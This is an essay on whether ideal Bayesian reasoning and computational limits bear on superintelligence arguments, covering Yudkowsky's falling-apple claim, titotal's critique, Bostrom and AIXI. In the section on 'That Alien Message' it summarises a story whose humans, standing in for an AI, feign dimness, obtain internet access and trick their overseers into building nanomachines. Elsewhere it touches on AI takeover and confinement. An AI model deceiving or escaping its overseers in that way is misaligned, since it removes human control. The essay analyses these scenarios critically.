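# Does intelligence alone overcome obstacles? Ideal Bayesian agents, real learners and the limits of computation

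## What an ideal Bayesian agent does and what it costs to compute

An ideal Bayesian agent is an imaginary reasoner that assigns a probability to every hypothesis, updates those probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Philosophers use it as a standard of rational belief, and economists use it as a standard of rational choice. Some arguments about superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, rely on a similar idea. They claim that if such a system drew every conclusion its evidence supports, few obstacles would stop it for long. But nobody can build the ideal agent. Even for problems of modest size, a brute-force version of the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe, so real learners, whether brains or computer programs, use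 estimates. How much that matters depends on what the calculation involves and how fast the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem.

### Updating and choosing

Suppose a car will not start. Before looking further, a mechanic gives a flat battery a probability of 20%, because about one in five such cars at the garage has one. That figure is the prior. The mechanic switches on the headlights and they glow dimly. Dim headlights turn up in 90% of cars with a flat battery and in 5% of cars that fail to start for some other reason. Out of 1,000 cars that will not start, then, 200 have flat batteries and 180 of those have dim lights, while 40 of the other 800 do. So 180 of the 220 cars with dim lights have a flat battery, and the mechanic's probability should rise to about 82%. This new figure is the posterior. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

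P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82

The same calculation is quicker in odds. Dim lights are 18 times as likely with a flat battery as without one (90% against 5%), and this number is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 18 gives 4.5 to 1, which is 82% again.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the procedure into steps. The reasoner sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero (in the garage example, the 780 cars with bright lights), then multiplies the remaining probabilities by one common factor so that they sum to 1 again. This keeps the ratios among them unchanged.

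The rule doesn't specify where the prior comes from. After seeing a hundred ravens, all black, most people expect the next one to be black too. Some consistent priors support that expectation, but others make a black raven less probable than it was before those sightings. Subjective Bayesians accept any consistent prior. Objective Bayesians also require probabilities to be spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to favour one. Two ideal agents with the same evidence can therefore disagree, and an ideal agent with an unlucky prior can be badly wrong.

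To choose an action, the agent needs utilities as well as beliefs. Utilities are numbers that measure how much it prefers one outcome to another. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it means either getting wet, with a utility of 0, or walking dry and free, with a utility of 10. The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry and free, the walker would rank the outcomes in the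 same order but should leave the umbrella, because the expected utility of leaving it would be 4.4. The agent therefore needs to know how strongly it prefers each outcome to the others, as well as how it ranks them.

### Knowing every consequence

An agent whose probabilities fit together must give every logical truth a probability of exactly 1, including theorems that no one has proved, because a logical truth holds in every possibility. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

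Human reasoners have to work out what their theories imply. In 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory of general relativity implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, even though he had gained no new data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology explains that this is awkward for Bayes' rule in its usual form, which allows a change of belief only in response to new evidence. An ideal agent would have seen what the theory implied for Mercury as soon as it considered the theory.

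Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives more everyday examples. A person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. Most people can check that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few could name the prime factors of 1591 if asked, although both tasks concern the same fact. Aaronson opens with Alan Turing's remark about the assumption that all the consequences of a fact come to mind along with it. Turing thought the assumption useful in many circumstances, but added that "one too easily forgets that it is false."

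The assumption also leaves real decision makers without advice. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a sure payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10^100-th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1. Standard Bayesian decision theory recommends working out the digit and choosing accordingly, which probably no one will ever manage. The sensible course is to treat the digit as a coin toss, worth 0.5 on average, and take the 0.6, but the theory cannot recommend this. The paper proposes a replacement theory for agents with limited computing power. Its agent keeps testing strategies that need little computation and follows those whose rewards turn out as high as predicted. The agent learns to bet well on such digits over a long series of bets, but the theory does not guarantee that its first bet will be good.

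Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a choice that no logically omniscient agent can make. Option A pays one half for certain. Option B pays 1 if the agent's own program picks A on this very problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent knows in advance which option it will pick. If it will pick A, then B pays 1 and it should switch to B, but if it will pick B, then B pays nothing and it should switch to A. They admit that the example is contrived, but two players who each try to predict the other are in a similar position.

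Some Bayesians respond by weakening the theory step by step, for instance by letting an agent have no opinion about a logical truth it has never considered. Others keep the ideal as a description of how beliefs ought to be, even if nobody can meet it. The ideal also appeals to statisticians who want software that weighs data better than a tired person does. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring judge that there is still no satisfying way to drop logical omniscience within a Bayesian framework, because several proposals replace it with another idealization.

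### The price of exact reasoning

The mechanic in the garage might want a complete model of the car. If the car has 30 parts, each of which either works or does not, and they can fail in any combination, a full table of probabilities needs an entry for each of the 2^30 combinations, a little over a billion. To find the probability of a flat battery given everything observed, a program adds up the entries that match the observations, then calculates the share of that total in which the battery is flat. Each additional part doubles the table, so 40 parts require about a trillion entries and 100 parts about 10^30.

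Not every problem needs the full table. If the 30 parts failed independently of one another, 30 numbers would be enough. In most real subjects, some variables affect each other and many do not, and much of the skill in building models is finding that structure. Oesterheld and colleagues make the strong claim that exact updating is feasible only where the environment is small or highly structured. Even with an accurate model, choosing the best action may mean finding the shortest route through dozens of cities or the best move against an opponent, which are hard problems in their own right.

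Computer scientists describe the time a computation takes by how it grows with the size of the problem, n. They call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n^2 or n^3. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n^2 steps. The fastest known way to split an n-digit number into primes on an ordinary computer takes time that grows roughly as 2 raised to the cube root of n, which outgrows any polynomial. This dividing line is a convention, and it gives absurd results for some methods on both sides. For example, a method that took n^10,000 steps would count as efficient but be useless. Aaronson defends the convention on the grounds that polynomial methods have turned out to be usable, and exponential ones unusable, often enough to make it helpful.

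Many problems have solutions that are easy to check. Anyone can quickly verify a finished Sudoku grid, even if it took hours to fill in. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check, so a fast method for one NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for all of those problems. Kurt Gödel recognized how much a fast method would matter in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. A machine can in principle find any proof of up to n symbols by trying every string of that length, but with n = 1,000 that means 2^1000 strings. A fast method would find a proof whenever a reasonably short one existed, which would bring a reasoner close to logical omniscience.

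No one has found such a method or proved that none exists. This open question is called P versus NP, and most experts expect that there is no such method. William Gasarch, a computer scientist, has polled researchers on it three times. *Guess Which Way?* (2024) reports that the share who thought no fast method exists rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Gasarch's own post on the last poll, *And the winner is Harambe!* (2019), gives about 80%, and I would not draw conclusions from the difference. Both accounts give 99% among people who know the problem well.

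NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst case, meaning its hardest instance, which may look nothing like the instances people meet. An instance that is hard for a program can also be easy for a person who notices a pattern. For example, 1,001 pigeons clearly cannot fit into 1,000 holes with at most one per hole. Aaronson describes how the standard logic-solving programs of 2011, given this puzzle as a formula, would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. Worst-case scoring can also reward timidity. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, points out that under such scoring, a reasoner who cannot solve a yes/no problem exactly does best by answering "50%" every time. MacFie proposes scoring performance on the mix of cases that come up in practice.

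The usual way to avoid computing the full table is approximate inference, which estimates the posterior instead of calculating it exactly. A program might simulate 10,000 cars that will not start, in the proportions its model gives, keep those with dim headlights and count the flat batteries. About 2,200 cars would remain, and the share with flat batteries would typically be within a percentage point of the exact 82%. That accuracy does not depend on the number of parts in each car. The method works poorly when the evidence is improbable, because few simulated cars match it. If the program had to match 20 more independent observations, each with an even chance of coming out as it did, only about one car in a million would match them all. Better sampling methods help in many such cases, but not in all. In medical diagnosis, for example, exact and approximate inference are both hard.

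### What faster hardware buys

The growth rate also determines how much a faster computer helps. For example, a computer that can barely solve a problem of size 50 in the time available might be replaced with a faster one.

| Cost grows as | Size today | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 50 | 50,000 | 50,000,000 |
| n^2 | 50 | about 1,580 | 50,000 |
| n^3 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
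| 2^n | 50 | about 60 | about 70 |

If running time grows as n^3, a thousandfold speed-up lets us solve a problem 10 times larger in the same time, because 10^3 is 1,000. If running time grows as 2^n, each thousandfold speed-up adds about 10 variables, because 2^10 is 1,024.

Physics limits the speed-ups. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system with a given energy to change from one distinguishable state to another, so energy limits the number of operations per second. Lloyd's figure assumes that the whole kilogram is converted into energy by E = mc^2. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't change the total. Lloyd stresses that engineers may never reach the limit. Ordinary laptops are far below it because nearly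 all their energy is locked in the mass of their parts.

Assume, generously, that this machine already has the full table and needs only one operation per entry. It could then process every combination of 168 yes/no variables in one second, 193 in a year, and 227 in the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang. A quantum computer running the best general search method would need only about the square root of the number of steps. This would roughly double the number of variables within reach, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

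These figures apply only to enumeration. Lloyd's machine could solve a problem of size 8 × 10^16 in the same second if it used a method whose number of steps grew as n^3. Algorithmic progress, a gain from better methods on the same hardware, can therefore help more than any machine. For example, factoring a number by trying every possible divisor takes time that grows roughly as 2^n. With the best known method, the number must be eight times as long before the exponent doubles. But mathematicians had to discover that method, and most experts doubt that a fast one exists for NP-hard problems in general.

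### When the evidence is missing

The mechanic's 82% is already exact, so further calculation won't improve it, but a voltmeter reading would. This is an informational limit, an obstacle that remains however much one computes, because the evidence does not determine the answer. A computational limit is an obstacle that remains when the evidence is sufficient but working out the answer takes too much computation. MacFie makes the same distinction between uncertainty about tomorrow's rain, where the reasoner lacks an observation, and uncertainty about an unproved mathematical statement, where the reasoner lacks only the reasoning.

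Enough computing power can break some secret codes but not others. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so an eavesdropper with enough computing power could recover the message from the intercepted data. With a one-time pad, the sender scrambles the message with a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once. Every possible message of that length then fits the intercepted text equally well, so an ideal Bayesian agent that read it would learn nothing about the message except its length.

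Gathering evidence often takes time because the reasoner has to wait for events or slow processes, which better reasoning can't speed up. Einstein predicted in 1911 that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, and astronomers observed the effect during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919. A perfect reasoner in 1911 could have calculated where the Moon's shadow would fall and which stars to photograph, but would still have had to wait for an eclipse. A good reasoner can get by with fewer experiments by picking the ones that best separate the rival hypotheses, and can learn more from old data, as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit.

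Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would overcome some obstacle therefore has to answer three questions. Does the argument require the ideal agent, or would a reasoner that is merely much better than people be enough? How far do the approximations that real systems use fall short of the ideal on the problems that matter? Where they fall short, would faster hardware close the gap?

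## The falling apple and the ideal reasoner in superintelligence arguments

*That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story with a moral by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, he claimed that a "Bayesian superintelligence" connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple. He added that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. Readers have argued for years over this claim about how much a superintelligence could learn from very little evidence.

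In Isaac Newton's theory, gravity is a force that pulls every pair of masses together. The force grows with the product of the masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. In general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, gravity is the curvature of space and time. The two theories give nearly identical predictions for apples, cannonballs and most planets, so astronomers needed very precise measurements to tell them apart.

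### The story and its moral

In the story, the average human has an IQ of 140 on today's scale and Einsteins are common. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, in a pattern of binary digits. The pattern stops after about a month and a half, and its 4,194,304 digits form a grid. Scientists study the grid for years and are left with two theories. It is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, which is a simple rule that repeatedly updates a grid of cells.

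Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 digits fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predict. Another ten years on, a third grid shows how the objects' motion changes, and physicists have to revise their equations. So even in Yudkowsky's story, there are some questions that brilliant people cannot settle through years of work until they get about two minutes of new data.

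The senders are slow and rather dim aliens who are probably running humanity as a simulation on their computer. The humans pretend to be less intelligent than they are, persuade the aliens to give them internet access, read the aliens' physics papers and trick someone into mixing vials whose contents produce the first in a series of tiny machines. This takes three alien days, or half a billion years for the humans. The humans in the story represent an AI that people have built.

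Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He supports the claim about the apple by arguing that the laws of physics are not very complicated and that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had invented the geometry used in general relativity before Einstein needed it. He also thinks that human civilization would come up with the theory if it had ten years to study each frame.

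He accepts that evidence has limits. One more binary digit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a digit provides no information about an uncorrelated quantity. But he thinks these limits lie far above anything his fictional scientists achieve, and he illustrates the gap with Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. He also says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no mind, not even a Bayesian superintelligence, will ever come close to using its sensory data efficiently.

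### Writing a theory down, ranking it and confirming it

The claim could mean that the agent writes down the equations of general relativity, ranks the theory high among its hypotheses, or confirms it against its rivals. Yudkowsky did not claim confirmation, since he allowed that Newton's theory might still be the dominant hypothesis after three frames. His phrase "a hypothesis under direct consideration" suggests that general relativity would be more than one formula on a very long list, but he did not say how probable the agent would consider it.

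An agent could write down the equations of general relativity without seeing an apple. Riemann presented his geometry in 1854, about sixty years before Einstein used it, and a system better at mathematics than Riemann and Einstein could presumably reach the same equations by exploring. It would have to explore intelligently. Some defenders of the claim guess that general relativity fits into less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. There are 2^8000 strings of that length, and Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could process only about 2^227 combinations in the age of the universe. Human mathematicians found a far shorter route by building on each other's ideas, so reaching the equations does not require an ideal agent.

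Producing Newton's formula is of little use by itself, since a monkey at a typewriter could do it, as the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) remarks in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* He thinks the important question is whether the frames give the agent knowledge it could use. He therefore takes Yudkowsky to mean that what the agent saw would lead it to rank Newton's theory near the top after three frames of an apple, and Einstein's reasonably high after one frame of an apple and one of grass.

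### What a webcam can detect

titotal grants that the first few images would teach such an agent a great deal. Suppose the apple turns slightly between two frames. Points near its middle shift further across the image than points near its edge, some markings disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. From this the agent could guess that it is looking at a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would let it compare two movements. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame falls about 5 millimetres before the second and another 16 before the third, so the agent could see that it is speeding up. After a few more frames it could be fairly sure that the acceleration is constant, and further frames would add less and less.

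The cause of the acceleration is harder to infer. Newton's theory implies that two apples falling side by side also pull on each other, but this pull is far too weak to see, so the webcam would show them falling in parallel. titotal estimates the force between two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart. The force is G × m × m / r^2, where G is the gravitational constant (6.67 × 10^-11 in standard units), m is the mass of each apple and r is the distance between them. That comes to 6.67 × 10^-11 × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.25, or about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons. Dividing by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10^-11 metres per second squared.

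| Quantity | titotal's figure | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Force between the apples | 2 × 10^-12 N | 2.7 × 10^-12 N |
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10^-12 m/s^2 | 2.7 × 10^-11 m/s^2 |
| Time until they meet in empty space | 5 days | about 30 hours |
| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |

His acceleration is a little over ten times too small, apparently because he did not divide the force by 0.1. Even with the correct value, the motion would be far too small for the webcam to detect. If the camera's view is a metre wide and 640 pixels across, each pixel covers about 1.6 millimetres. In ten seconds each apple would move about a millionth of a pixel. Over the three frames, which span a fifteenth of a second, it would move about 6 × 10^-14 metres, roughly a thousandth of the radius of a hydrogen atom.

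Averaging over a huge number of videos would remove random errors in measuring the tiny gravitational pull between two apples, but not errors that always point the same way. titotal puts the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times that pull. If two nearby apples change the airflow so that it pushes them very slightly towards each other, averaging more videos will only measure that push more precisely, and an agent that has never heard of wind would have no way to subtract it.

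He goes further and argues that apples falling in parallel count against Newton's theory, which seems too strong. The observation rules out a strong attraction between apples, but Newton's theory with the correct value of G predicts that no attraction will be visible, so the observation isn't evidence against it. An agent that did not know G would lower the probability of large values and still consider small ones possible.

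Many other theories fit the video just as well. The camera could be in a steadily accelerating spaceship. The ground could exert a constant force on everything above it, or objects could speed up downwards unless something stops them. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the agent has to suppose that an object about 10^25 times as massive as the apple lies off-screen, with its centre millions of metres away. Defenders reply that this is an obvious next step once an agent thinks of attraction between masses. Perhaps it is, but the agent would still need to know how the force changes with distance. Near the Earth's surface, gravity weakens by about 3 parts in 10 million for each metre of height. The apple falls about two centimetres during the three frames, so the force on it changes by only about 6 parts in a billion.

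Physicists measured these things by building situations in which only one unknown mattered. titotal gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who measured the gravitational attraction between balls in the 1790s. He used a torsion balance, a rod hanging from a thin wire that twists under a very small sideways force. He set a ball of about 160 kilograms near it and enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. Because the rod moved sideways, the Earth's much stronger downward pull did not hide the effect. Webcam footage of everyday events would not include an experiment like this.

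The bent blade of grass has the same problem. An agent could model the grass as thin sheets with some stiffness and a downward force, and get shapes that look right. But the stiffness comes from structures inside the plant that do not show up on a webcam, and the agent does not know the blade's density either. A heavy, stiff blade and a light, floppy one can bend by the same amount.

Some defenders have suggested starting with light instead of gravity, since the physics of light led Einstein towards relativity. But a webcam records only three numbers for each pixel, its brightness through red, green and blue filters. Even if the agent could reconstruct the full spectrum, titotal argues, it would need to know about temperature to interpret the glow of a hot object.

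People have also cited a real program as support for Yudkowsky's claim. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University reported that their software had found laws of motion in recordings of swinging pendulums. Critics in an online discussion replied that the researchers had done most of the work by picking heavy pendulums that air hardly slows, turning the video into a short list of positions and speeds, and setting the program to look for quantities that stay constant. Yudkowsky agreed that the result did not support his claim about a superintelligence.

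### Millions of bits and a likelihood ratio of 1

A reply to titotal starts from the amount of data in an image. If each bit of evidence can at best halve the remaining probability, about 8,000 well-chosen bits would be enough to single out one theory among all those 8,000 bits long. A 640 × 480 colour frame at 24 bits per pixel holds about 7.4 million bits. Three frames hold about 22 million, nearly 3,000 times the number needed to single out the theory.

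Most of those raw bits are redundant, because neighbouring pixels usually look alike and the second and third frames repeat most of the first. By Yudkowsky's own rule, this repetition adds no information. Much of what remains after compression describes this particular scene, including the apple's colour, its dents and the direction of the light. titotal compares a 400-megapixel photograph with one from a Game Boy camera, both taken with the lens cap on. The first has far more pixels, but you can't learn anything about the room from either.

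The more basic problem is that evidence moves the odds between two theories only if they give it different probabilities. Suppose an agent begins with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of Newton's theory over Einstein's. If both theories give the observed pixels the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1:

odds after the frames = 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 to 1

The agent could watch three million such frames and the odds would still be 1,000 to 1. All 22 million bits might help it reject other theories, such as one that predicts apples float, without helping it choose between these two.

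Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity predict slightly different falls. At the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's gravity by something of the order of one part in a billion. Over a fall of two centimetres, that is about 10^-11 metres, a hundred million times smaller than a pixel. An agent that doesn't know the strength of gravity beforehand could also account for such a difference by very slightly adjusting its estimate of that strength.

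Astronomers distinguished between Newton's theory and general relativity by looking where their predictions differ enough to measure. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts a little with each orbit, and Newton's theory leaves part of that shift unexplained. titotal gives the unexplained part as 38 arcseconds a century, which was Urbain Le Verrier's estimate in 1859. The accepted value is about 43 arcseconds, or roughly a hundredth of a degree, and general relativity accounts for it. The other early test was the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds at the edge of the Sun. The agent has no such evidence unless its webcam footage also includes astronomical observations.

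So the three frames contain too little information to confirm general relativity, even for an ideal Bayesian agent with unlimited computation. Whether the agent would rank the theory highly is harder to say, because the ranking between Newton's theory and Einstein's has to come from the prior.

A common choice of prior favours theories with short descriptions. Newton's formula looks shorter to most people. Some defenders think this reflects how schools teach physics, since Einstein's equations also fit on one line if you take the geometry of curved spaces as given. An agent already fluent in that geometry might consider the two theories about equally simple, but it would have done so before it saw the apple. Either way, the rule that things accelerate downwards at a constant rate is shorter than both and fits the same frames.

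The defenders' best answer is that a theory has to explain more than the fall, including the atoms in the apple and the people who built the camera. An agent could ask which simple laws would produce a universe containing apples, cameras and people who film things, and laws like ours might rank highly. titotal anticipated this answer. He had asked readers to study two images, one of an apple and one of grass, without first telling them that both were computer graphics. The programs that made the images contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a picture of an apple can exist without the physics that governs real apples. Someone could reply that the artist still lived in a universe with laws, and that an agent could reason about the artist instead.

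At this point the argument needs something like the ideal agent. Each hypothesis is now an entire universe, with a description of where the camera is and how it encodes its images, and that description might take many more bits than the laws themselves. Nobody has compared these hypotheses, so we don't know where general relativity would rank. I don't see how a real system could do the comparison exactly, and the result of an approximate one might depend heavily on which shortcuts the system took.

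### Who assumes an ideal reasoner?

The apple passage comes from a single story, but Keith Adams (2026), a technology investor who opposes drastic restrictions on AI research, makes a broader criticism in his essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. Adams complains that people who debate what a superintelligence could do usually begin by giving it "godlike computational powers", then skip to whether it could deceive people, seize the power grid or coerce a graduate student into mixing chemicals. He thinks they should start with computational complexity. Many ordinary goals involve NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities or the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag, and cleverness does not make those problems easy.

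Adams is right that no mind can avoid the computation that a problem requires. But his examples do not show that this limit would stop a superintelligence from doing the things he lists. NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case. Delivery companies plan good routes every day without proving that they are the shortest, and people deceive and coerce each other without solving any problem that is hard in the mathematical sense. He also proposes confining AI systems behind hard problems, as cryptographers do with secret messages. But cryptographers choose problems that they believe are hard in nearly every randomly generated case, and there is no such assurance about problems in biology or politics. Adams says that he has no way to translate cryptography directly into AI safety.

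He does not quote an argument that assumes unlimited computation. A likely place to find one is *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), which brought the subject to a wide audience. *Superintelligence* devotes a box to an "optimal Bayesian agent", the ideal Bayesian agent with a prior that favours simpler possible worlds, but says it is impossible to build. Bostrom's example is a computer monitor floating in empty space, with a million pixels that are each permanently on or off. The monitor has 2^1,000,000 possible states, each a possible world. That number has more than 300,000 digits and exceeds the number of computations Bostrom expects ever to take place in the observable universe, so no agent could list these worlds, let alone assign each one a probability.

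Bostrom describes AI research as a search for shortcuts that give up some optimality or generality but keep enough to perform well in the areas that matter. He still treats the Bayesian ideal as a standard for judging approximations, and says theorists can sometimes use it to work out what an optimal agent would do in a special case.

Yudkowsky (2015) takes a similar view of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He compares it to the perfectly round rolling sphere in a physics exercise. The sphere is unrealistic, but he thinks that anyone who can't picture it will not understand more complicated cases.

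In an online discussion of the same dispute from around 2015, a critic complained that people who warn about AI seem to treat a superintelligence as a near-optimal Bayesian reasoner, close to all-knowing. A defender asked for a single statement by a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute that made better sense as a claim about a near-optimal Bayesian than as a claim about a system as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. The critic conceded that they might not say "near-optimal" outright, but thought that ideal models had shaped their intuitions, and quoted the passage about the apple. The defender replied that the worries had other sources, namely that people differ a lot in ability even though their brains are similar, that brains have known hardware limits, and that evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible design at its first attempt.

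I think both had a point. The apple passage is the natural answer to the defender's challenge, because its conclusion is about how much can be learned from almost no data. Even so, Yudkowsky's stated reason for believing that conclusion was what a human civilization could do with ten years per frame. Some people who share his general worries decline to defend the three-frame claim and say that nothing they care about depends on it.

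Yudkowsky's more recent work with Nate Soares, the president of his institute, compares machines with people and with the limits of physics. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists reasons to think that human brains are far from what physics allows. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, they add that machines could get near those limits. One of their arguments is about speed. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If imitating one firing took a thousand switches in a row, a machine could still think 1,000,000,000 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000 times as fast as a person. They say the figure illustrates what is physically possible and does not predict how much computation simulating a neuron would take.

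"Near the limits of physics" is a bold claim, but it does not mean "near the Bayesian ideal", because even a computer at the physical limit could not enumerate the states of Bostrom's monitor. Yudkowsky and Soares also say their argument may not depend on such a machine, because an AI that is strongly superior on only one or two dimensions might gain a decisive advantage.

Work on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development, also need not assume an ideal reasoner. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* notes that progress can run to infinity in simplified models, calls this implausible in reality, and examines how far progress can go before it reaches effective limits.

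### When being better than people is enough

Most conclusions in this literature compare an AI with its human opponents or colleagues. I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Turing on codebreaking, argued in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. That argument, which Bostrom quotes, requires a machine that is better at engineering than human engineers. It doesn't require exact Bayesian updating, though whether the improvements would keep coming quickly is a separate question. Neither does persuading people, breaking into computers or planning a campaign. People already do these things imperfectly, and an AI would only have to do them better than the people trying to stop it.

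Even the plot of *That Alien Message* depends on speed and access to information and equipment, not on perfect reasoning. Its humans spend decades on wrong or incomplete theories and correct them when new grids arrive. They win because they think about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens (half a billion years in three days), and because they can read the results of the aliens' experiments and use their laboratories. The assumed speed advantage is much larger than the factor of 10,000 in the 2025 supplement.

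As titotal acknowledges, a real AI would also have far more data than three frames. It could read physics textbooks, which already contain general relativity and the measurements behind it. Some researchers train language models only on old texts to see whether they can anticipate later discoveries, and even those models start with centuries of other people's observations. The limits titotal describes would matter where nobody has yet taken the measurement that distinguishes between rival theories.

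Arguments about superintelligence depend on the ideal reasoner when their conclusions require an AI to succeed without new measurements. For example, someone might claim that an AI could work out new physics from a little old data, or design an unfamiliar machine that works the first time without tests. A system that was merely better than people would need a lot of luck to do either reliably. Even an ideal agent would need luck if the data fit several theories equally well.

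Yudkowsky and Soares make a weaker claim. In their supplement's discussion of nanotechnology, they accept that AIs would have to spend some time on physical tests, but expect that the delay would probably not hinder a superintelligence much. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they suggest ways to shorten it. An AI could run many tests at once and untangle the messy results by thinking harder. Or it could ask a laboratory for one bacterium with the genetic code for all the drugs it wanted to make, instead of ordering the drugs one by one.

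These are sensible tactics, and human scientists use versions of them. The time they would save depends on the experiment. The bacterium *E. coli* needs about 20 minutes to divide even in good conditions, which would feel like about 139 days to a mind running 10,000 times as fast as ours. The mind could use that time to choose its next experiment carefully, so it would probably need fewer experiments, but thinking would not make the bacterium divide any sooner.

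Being better than people may also not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated much larger societies with brains no different from their opponents', as evidence that modest advantages can be decisive. The conquistadors had better weapons and ships, but they also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population they were fighting. The example shows that a small group can win, but it leaves unclear how much of the victory came from knowledge or planning. A review of their book in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, says Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled several questions, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

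## AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run

The best defence of the falling-apple claim requires an agent to compare whole universes, so the agent needs a prior that covers all of them. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in the 1960s. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter used it to define an ideal agent in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent, now known as AIXI, has unlimited computing power and assumes only that some computer program could generate its surroundings. Its definition is exact enough for mathematicians to prove theorems about it, including some that show its weaknesses.

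### Weighing every program

Solomonoff treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints binary digits. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^-ℓ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The probability of seeing a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

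M(x) = Σ 2^(-ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Suppose the digits so far are 010101 and only three programs fit them (in reality infinitely many would). A 10-bit program predicts that the next digit is 0, while a 13-bit and a 15-bit program predict 1. Their weights are in the ratio 32 to 4 to 1, so the probability of a 0 is 32/37, or about 86%. If the next digit turns out to be 1, the 10-bit program is ruled out and the other two share all the probability.

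This method learns quickly. Suppose it always predicts the digit with more weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates the programs that predicted the wrong digit, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the weight of the program that produces the digits. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

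No computer can compute M. A computer could run all the programs in parallel and add a program's weight whenever its output began with x. The total would rise towards M(x), but nobody could tell how far it still had to go, because a program that has printed nothing for a year might still print x.

A cleverer method could not compute Solomonoff's predictions either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves this by contradiction. If a program could compute the predictions, a slightly longer program could use them to print the less probable digit at every step. Solomonoff's method would then mispredict every digit of an endless sequence. But a program of finite length produces that sequence, so the method can make only a finite number of mistakes on it.

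### From predicting to acting

AIXI applies the same weights to environments. An environment is a program q that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and numerical rewards. A policy p is a complete plan, with an action for every possible history. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines AIXI's choice in a form equivalent to this:

take the next action of the policy p that maximizes Σ 2^(-ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)

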